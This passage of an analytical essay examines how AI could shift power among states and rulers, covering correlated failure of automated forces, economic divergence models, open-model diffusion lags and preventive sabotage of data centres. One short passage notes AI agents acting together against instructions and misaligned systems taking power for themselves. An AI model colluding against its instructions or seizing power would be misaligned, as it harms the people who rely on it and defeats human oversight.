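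Automated forces may also fail together. Suppose a government orders ten army units to fire on a crowd, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. All ten will obey only about 11 percent of the time, but the chance that all ten refuse is about one in ten million. If the government instead uses ten copies of one model that respond identically, again with a 20 percent chance of refusal, it gets full obedience 80 percent of the time and none the other 20 percent. On average two units in ten refuse in either case, but the identical copies are far more likely to leave the government with no force at all. An enemy that found one flaw in the model could also disable all ten copies at once.

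A ruler could reduce this risk by using several different models or keeping some human units. Different models would coordinate less well than identical copies, and human units could refuse orders.

The AI systems themselves might not obey. Imas and colleagues note that large groups of AI agents have sometimes acted together against their instructions. One reply in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI would have to trust it with the operation and could not easily use other people to control it. Misaligned systems, which pursue aims other than their users', could then take power for themselves more easily, because the ruler would no longer depend on the people who could have stopped them.

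An obedient army also doesn't make a hostile population productive. Another commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that no practical number of robots could protect mines and factories from the people living around them, unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel those people. The essay's defenders reply that popular support matters less when robots do the mining and manufacturing. Who is right depends partly on how much of the economy still needs people. A ruler whose income comes from automated mines has much less reason to bargain with the population than one whose income comes from a city of engineers and shopkeepers.

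### More secure regimes in states of any size

Automated force would probably do more to protect rulers from their own people than to enlarge their states. An automated police force that obeyed the ruler could make revolt or mutiny almost hopeless in a city-state or a large country without changing the borders of either.

That protection would not extend to every rival. If a government needs 50,000 soldiers to hold its capital, a few plotters can seldom replace it. If 500 people run machines that do the same work, the government has to keep only those 500 loyal, but a plotter also has to win over far fewer people. Rulers could become less secure even as their states become more secure. The risk of a coup would depend largely on whether one person could command the whole force or several groups had to approve its use. Dividing control makes a coup harder, but it also forces the ruler back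 into some of the bargaining that automation would otherwise let them avoid.

Obedience does affect borders indirectly. Loyal machines would shrink the fraction of the population that a dictator in the size-of-states model has to keep content, which favours larger states. They would also make secession harder and reduce the number of soldiers needed to occupy conquered land, so a large state could hold provinces that would otherwise have broken away. But its neighbours' machines might be just as loyal, and a government that can't be undermined from within is harder to conquer because an invader can't count on the defending army deserting.

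## Whether an early lead becomes lasting dominance

Contest models start from each side's current forces or budgets, so they can show that a leader is favoured but not whether its lead will last. A government ahead in AI might use its extra income and better technology to get further ahead, but its rivals might copy what it has done at much lower cost and catch up. The outcome depends largely on which process is faster.

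### A leader and a follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models this race for RAND, an American research organisation. The model has two blocs that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. It tracks the leader's advantage in technology quality, AI deployment (how widely its economy uses AI), computing hardware and other capital. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if these advantages reinforce one another so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

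Better technology makes AI worth deploying more widely, and wider deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology, deploys AI in its own economy and builds its own data centres.

When hardware is plentiful, four numbers decide the outcome. Let a be the rate at which the technology gap would close by itself, and b the same rate for the deployment gap. Let β be how strongly a deployment gap widens the technology gap, and ρ how strongly a technology gap widens the deployment gap. If a and b are positive, the leader pulls away when

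βρ > ab.

Suppose a and b are both 0.2, and the leader starts 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment. If capital adjusts quickly, the leader's income starts 21 percent higher than the follower's. After twenty years, that lead shrinks to less than 3 percent if β and ρ are both 0.1, but the leader's income grows to about four times the follower's if they are both 0.3.

A hardware shortage changes the condition, because a bloc learns only from the AI it can actually run. Let c be the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself, and μ how strongly extra income widens it. The leader now pulls away when

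βμ > a(c − μ).

A chip shortage restrains a leader only while the leader can't buy enough hardware to overcome it. In one of Sytsma's examples, a, b and c are all 0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the leader would pull away, because βρ (0.08) exceeds ab (0.0225). With scarce hardware the gap closes, because βμ (0.01) is less than the other side of the condition (0.015). But if the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware, βμ would rise to 0.02 and the other side would fall to 0.0075, so the leader would pull away despite the shortage.

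### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing values at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years. At the extreme, the leader was about sevenfold ahead in technology, deployment and hardware before the follower could respond.

The gaps tended to close in about 21 percent of the runs and to widen in the rest. About half of all runs produced a 100-fold gap in income within twenty years. With a gap that large, a leader investing a tenth of its income in hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten. In the remaining 28 percent of runs, the leader's income was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's after twenty years. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with 100-fold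 gaps from 42 to 60 percent but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

These results depend heavily on whether better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. If it does so strongly enough, the technology gap widens by itself and the parameter *a* is negative. *a* was negative in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. But Sytsma drew *a* from a range that was five-eighths negative, and in this model a negative *a* always makes the leader pull away, so most of the divergence follows from the choice of range. Of the roughly 1,500 runs where the technology gap tended to close, only 82 (about 5 percent) reached a 100-fold gap, nearly all because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware.

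The extreme end of that range is also open to question. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast, and that an eighth of the extra speed would become a lasting advantage for the leader. Under these assumptions the leader pulls away at a constant rate, but the model multiplies that rate by the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's. Once that ratio exceeds about 2.7, the lead grows faster than the calculation supports.

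Sytsma also stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not by itself let a leader compel others by force. If both blocs spent the same share of income on weapons, the ratio formula with decisiveness at 1 would give the leader 57 percent of what they fought over if its income were 1.3 times the other bloc's, and 99 percent if it were 100 times. But that formula leaves out nuclear deterrence. The American economy is already well over a hundred times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons.

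### How delay reduces the follower's options

Sytsma then takes the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and lets the follower intervene once the gap reaches fivefold. The most effective policy, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, is for the follower to obstruct the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slow its research.

| Cause of the widening gap | Weak denial | Medium denial | Strong denial |
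|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Deployment and hardware investment alone | 30% | 68% | 93% |

Each percentage is the share of 100-fold gaps that the follower avoids by year twenty. A milder policy, which uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, prevents less than 1 percent of these gaps when technology reinforces itself and at most 19 percent otherwise.

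Strong denial against self-reinforcing technology works about a quarter of the time if it starts early, and half as often if the follower waits for a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that an intervention's timing may matter more than its strength. This is less clear when hardware investment drives the gap, because strong denial then still works after some delay, while weak denial often fails. But the second row of the table is based on only about 80 runs.

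A follower also needs some control over the leader's supplies to carry out such a policy. In practice, the United States, which is ahead, restricts China's access to AI chips. A follower without comparable leverage would have to catch up by other means.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Two economies that both grow at 2 percent a year stay the same size relative to each other. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that AGI could end this stability. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. A simple formula for this is

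Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size. The table uses k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

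In year 50 the larger economy's output would become infinite, so the formula must stop applying before then. How dominant the leader gets depends on how long growth keeps accelerating before energy, materials or the limits of technology slow it down. Forethought thinks output might eventually double within weeks, but most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a trading bloc of all other countries. A country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought considers this plausible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise could take the United States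 to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes many specialised steps in different countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to recreate the missing ones. Forethought replies that if everyone's output fell to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It adds that the country could decouple gradually, or use the threat of leaving to demand favourable terms. The first argument assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it, while the others lost only a third of theirs, the leader would have 20 percent of the original total and the others about 27 percent.

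Forethought finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer. The leader has to invent new technology, while others can copy it. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement alone made similar models easier to build. Competitors can train their models on the answers of any model they can pay to use, and a foreign buyer can take a robot apart to copy it.

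Companies in the leading country would also profit from spreading its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their models to foreign manufacturers. For example, German workers might build advanced robots in German factories by following an American model's instructions. If those robots could build more robots, Germany would have its own growing stock of them.

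Forethought therefore concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. It would have to forbid profitable sales and accept a smaller economy in the short run for a larger share of the world economy later. Forethought thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power at home might also try to block diffusion. But the coalition's members might fear being left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25.

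A leader that succeeded might still lose its advantage once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

A company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, which has roughly $400 trillion of physical capital, such as buildings and machines. Forethought calculates that a company with $1 trillion could overtake that total in nine months if its capital doubled every month. If doubling took a year, which Forethought at first thought more likely soon after AGI, overtaking would take almost nine years, and competitors would probably have comparable AI long before then.

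### How quickly AI spreads

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018) expected AI to spread quickly if its military uses stayed close to its commercial ones. He compared railways with stealth technology. Railways could carry armies, but businesses also wanted them for freight, so dense networks soon covered much of the world and no country kept a lasting advantage. Stealth technology has no civilian market and is complex and expensive, so few countries can copy it. Horowitz also described a less equal future, in which the best military AI depends on secret research or on more computing than most countries can afford.

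Parts of both futures already exist. Armed forces use commercial models, but developing a frontier model now costs far more than most countries can afford. Open-weight models make that cost matter less. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

The lag is somewhat longer for skills that matter in war. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six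 months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

Even ten months is short compared with the timescales in Sytsma's model, where the fastest simulated diffusion takes about 2.3 years to halve a technology gap. If today's leaders stopped improving, open models would probably match them in about a year or less. The simulations may therefore overstate how often a leader extends its lead under present conditions, although that could change if advances in AI began to speed up further AI research.

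The measured lags, though, only count back from an open model to the date when a closed model first did as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index where the best closed model already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long closing that gap would take. The comparisons also cover only released models, so a developer that kept its strongest model to itself would be further ahead than they suggest.

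A lag of a few months could also become more dangerous if growth accelerated. Suppose a follower stays one year behind the larger economy in the growth example. Its output is 9.1 against the leader's 10 in year 40, but 50 against 100 in year 49.

Despite American controls on chip exports, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, at least in the models they release. The controls may have lengthened the lag, but they probably do more to limit how many copies of a model China can run, since even a large Huawei data centre has only a small fraction of the capacity of the world's largest. In Sytsma's terms, the technology gap is small but the hardware gap may be large. The present controls also don't show what a blockade of models would do. Developers now publish some of their methods and sell access to their models around the world, and a government determined to stay ahead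 could restrict both.

States with the same technology can also differ in how well they use it. By the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Horowitz notes that Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct its armies quickly. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but at first used its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships, while the United States and Japan turned carriers into mobile airfields. As AI models spread, a better-organised follower can therefore overtake the leader, while a poorly organised one can stay behind even with the same models.

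### When outside powers prevent hegemony

A follower that can't keep up might still avoid conquest if other powers get in the leader's way. Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, model societies that fight over a region's land for many generations. Hegemony means that one society holds all of it. Outsiders, whom geography protects from attack, can disrupt every society in the region. A society's security depends on the ratio

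(its own force + outsiders' force) ÷ (its opponents' force + outsiders' force).

The society very rarely loses land once the ratio of forces is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and a hegemon with a force of 100 faces no opponents inside the region. If the outsiders' force is 10, the ratio is 110 to 10, or 11, and the hegemon is secure. If their force is 50, the ratio is 150 to 50, or 3, and a rebellion has a good chance of breaking the hegemony. Long hegemonies are therefore possible when outsiders are weak, and the hegemon is usually the society with the most force for its land. Strong outsiders prevent any tendency towards hegemony. Levine and Modica add that a society with superior technology should become the hegemon if institutions are the same everywhere and outsiders are weak.

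By one estimate, a single state ruled China for about 72 percent of the time since 221 BCE, and Egypt for 87 percent of the period from 2686 to 1069 BCE. India and post-Roman continental Europe had a hegemon only briefly. They also faced outsiders with larger populations relative to their own. Central Asia had about 5 percent of India's population and England about 8 percent of continental Europe's, while Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's. But these are only a few regions, and population is a crude measure of an outsider's strength, since the Mongols conquered China despite being so few.

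In *Survival of the Weakest*, Levine and Modica (2022) define outsiders more generally as powers that can reach others but are hard to reach themselves. Technology can create or remove that protection. The English Channel did not stop the Romans, but after 1400 better ships and standing navies let England intervene on the continent without much risk of invasion. Outsiders also help rebels, as France did when it sent soldiers and a fleet to support the American Revolution.

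In a contest for the whole world, no state is outside the contested region, so a state can act as an outsider only if technology or difficult terrain protects it. Nuclear-armed states fit this role well because they can strike a would-be hegemon that can't safely attack them. Cheap precision weapons have given others, such as the Houthis, a weaker form of the same protection.

Frontier AI might remove that protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that it could reveal the positions of nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable a missile defence that stops retaliation. If only the leader had such systems, today's nuclear powers would no longer be outsiders in Levine and Modica's sense. Cheap weapons alone probably couldn't replace a lost nuclear deterrent, because many of them can deny territory or disrupt trade without threatening the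 leader's survival. So far AI has strengthened outsiders more than it has weakened them, but that could reverse if one state gained a large enough lead in frontier AI.

### Whether rivals would strike first

A rival that expects to lose its protection has a reason to attack early. Suppose the two economies in the growth example each turn all their output into force and fight for everything the other has. With decisiveness at 1, the smaller one has a 33 percent chance of winning at the start, 14 percent in year 40 and 2 percent in year 49. If war costs the smaller economy 20 percent of the prize, it does better by fighting at the start than by waiting until year 49. By year 40 it is too late to attack, because the war would cost more than the chance of winning is worth. The incentive to attack is greatest when the leader's advantage is small, which is also when the evidence that the advantage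 will become decisive is weakest.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state that tries to gain a monopoly on the most powerful AI must expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, since sabotage is less damaging than war. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers. Rivals could begin with spying and then secretly corrupt a model's training data or blackmail insiders into tampering with it. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the centre itself.

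Defending against all of this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues say no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars and make later expansion very hard. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

Their historical examples only partly support the expectation that rivals would strike. Stuxnet, a computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, shows that states do sabotage projects they fear. But the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and did not do it, and nobody acted on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In both cases a state let a rival become a nuclear power rather than start a war to stop it. Rivals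 might accept more risk to prevent a permanent monopoly, but only if they believed one was coming.

Sabotage is also risky for the state that attempts it. The leader could retaliate, and if it has nuclear weapons, these deter a bombing raid on its data centres just as they deter an invasion. A cyberattack would be safer but might only delay the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and placing data centres far from cities. They also want inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, which may be hard because the same company and chips can serve both.

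Who tends to start wars may affect the long-run balance of power as much as who tends to win them. *Conflict initiation function shapes the evolution of persistent outcomes in group conflict* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto, 2024) models rare wars in which even a weak attacker has some chance of success. If stronger groups are more likely to start wars, one of them ends up with everything and usually keeps it, because the others seldom rebel. Power stays evenly divided if weaker groups are more likely to start them. Preventive attacks by followers could therefore preserve a balance of power, but only while those attacks have some chance of working. The model does not cover a leader that could block every attack.

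Sabotage is better suited to stopping a single project that is about to produce a decisive breakthrough, because rivals would at least know what to attack. A lead that grew through ordinary investment would be spread across many companies and data centres, most of them serving civilian customers, and there might never be an obvious moment to strike. In Sytsma's simulations, this slower kind of lead is also the one that followers could still reverse after it had become large, so rivals would have less need to risk sabotage.
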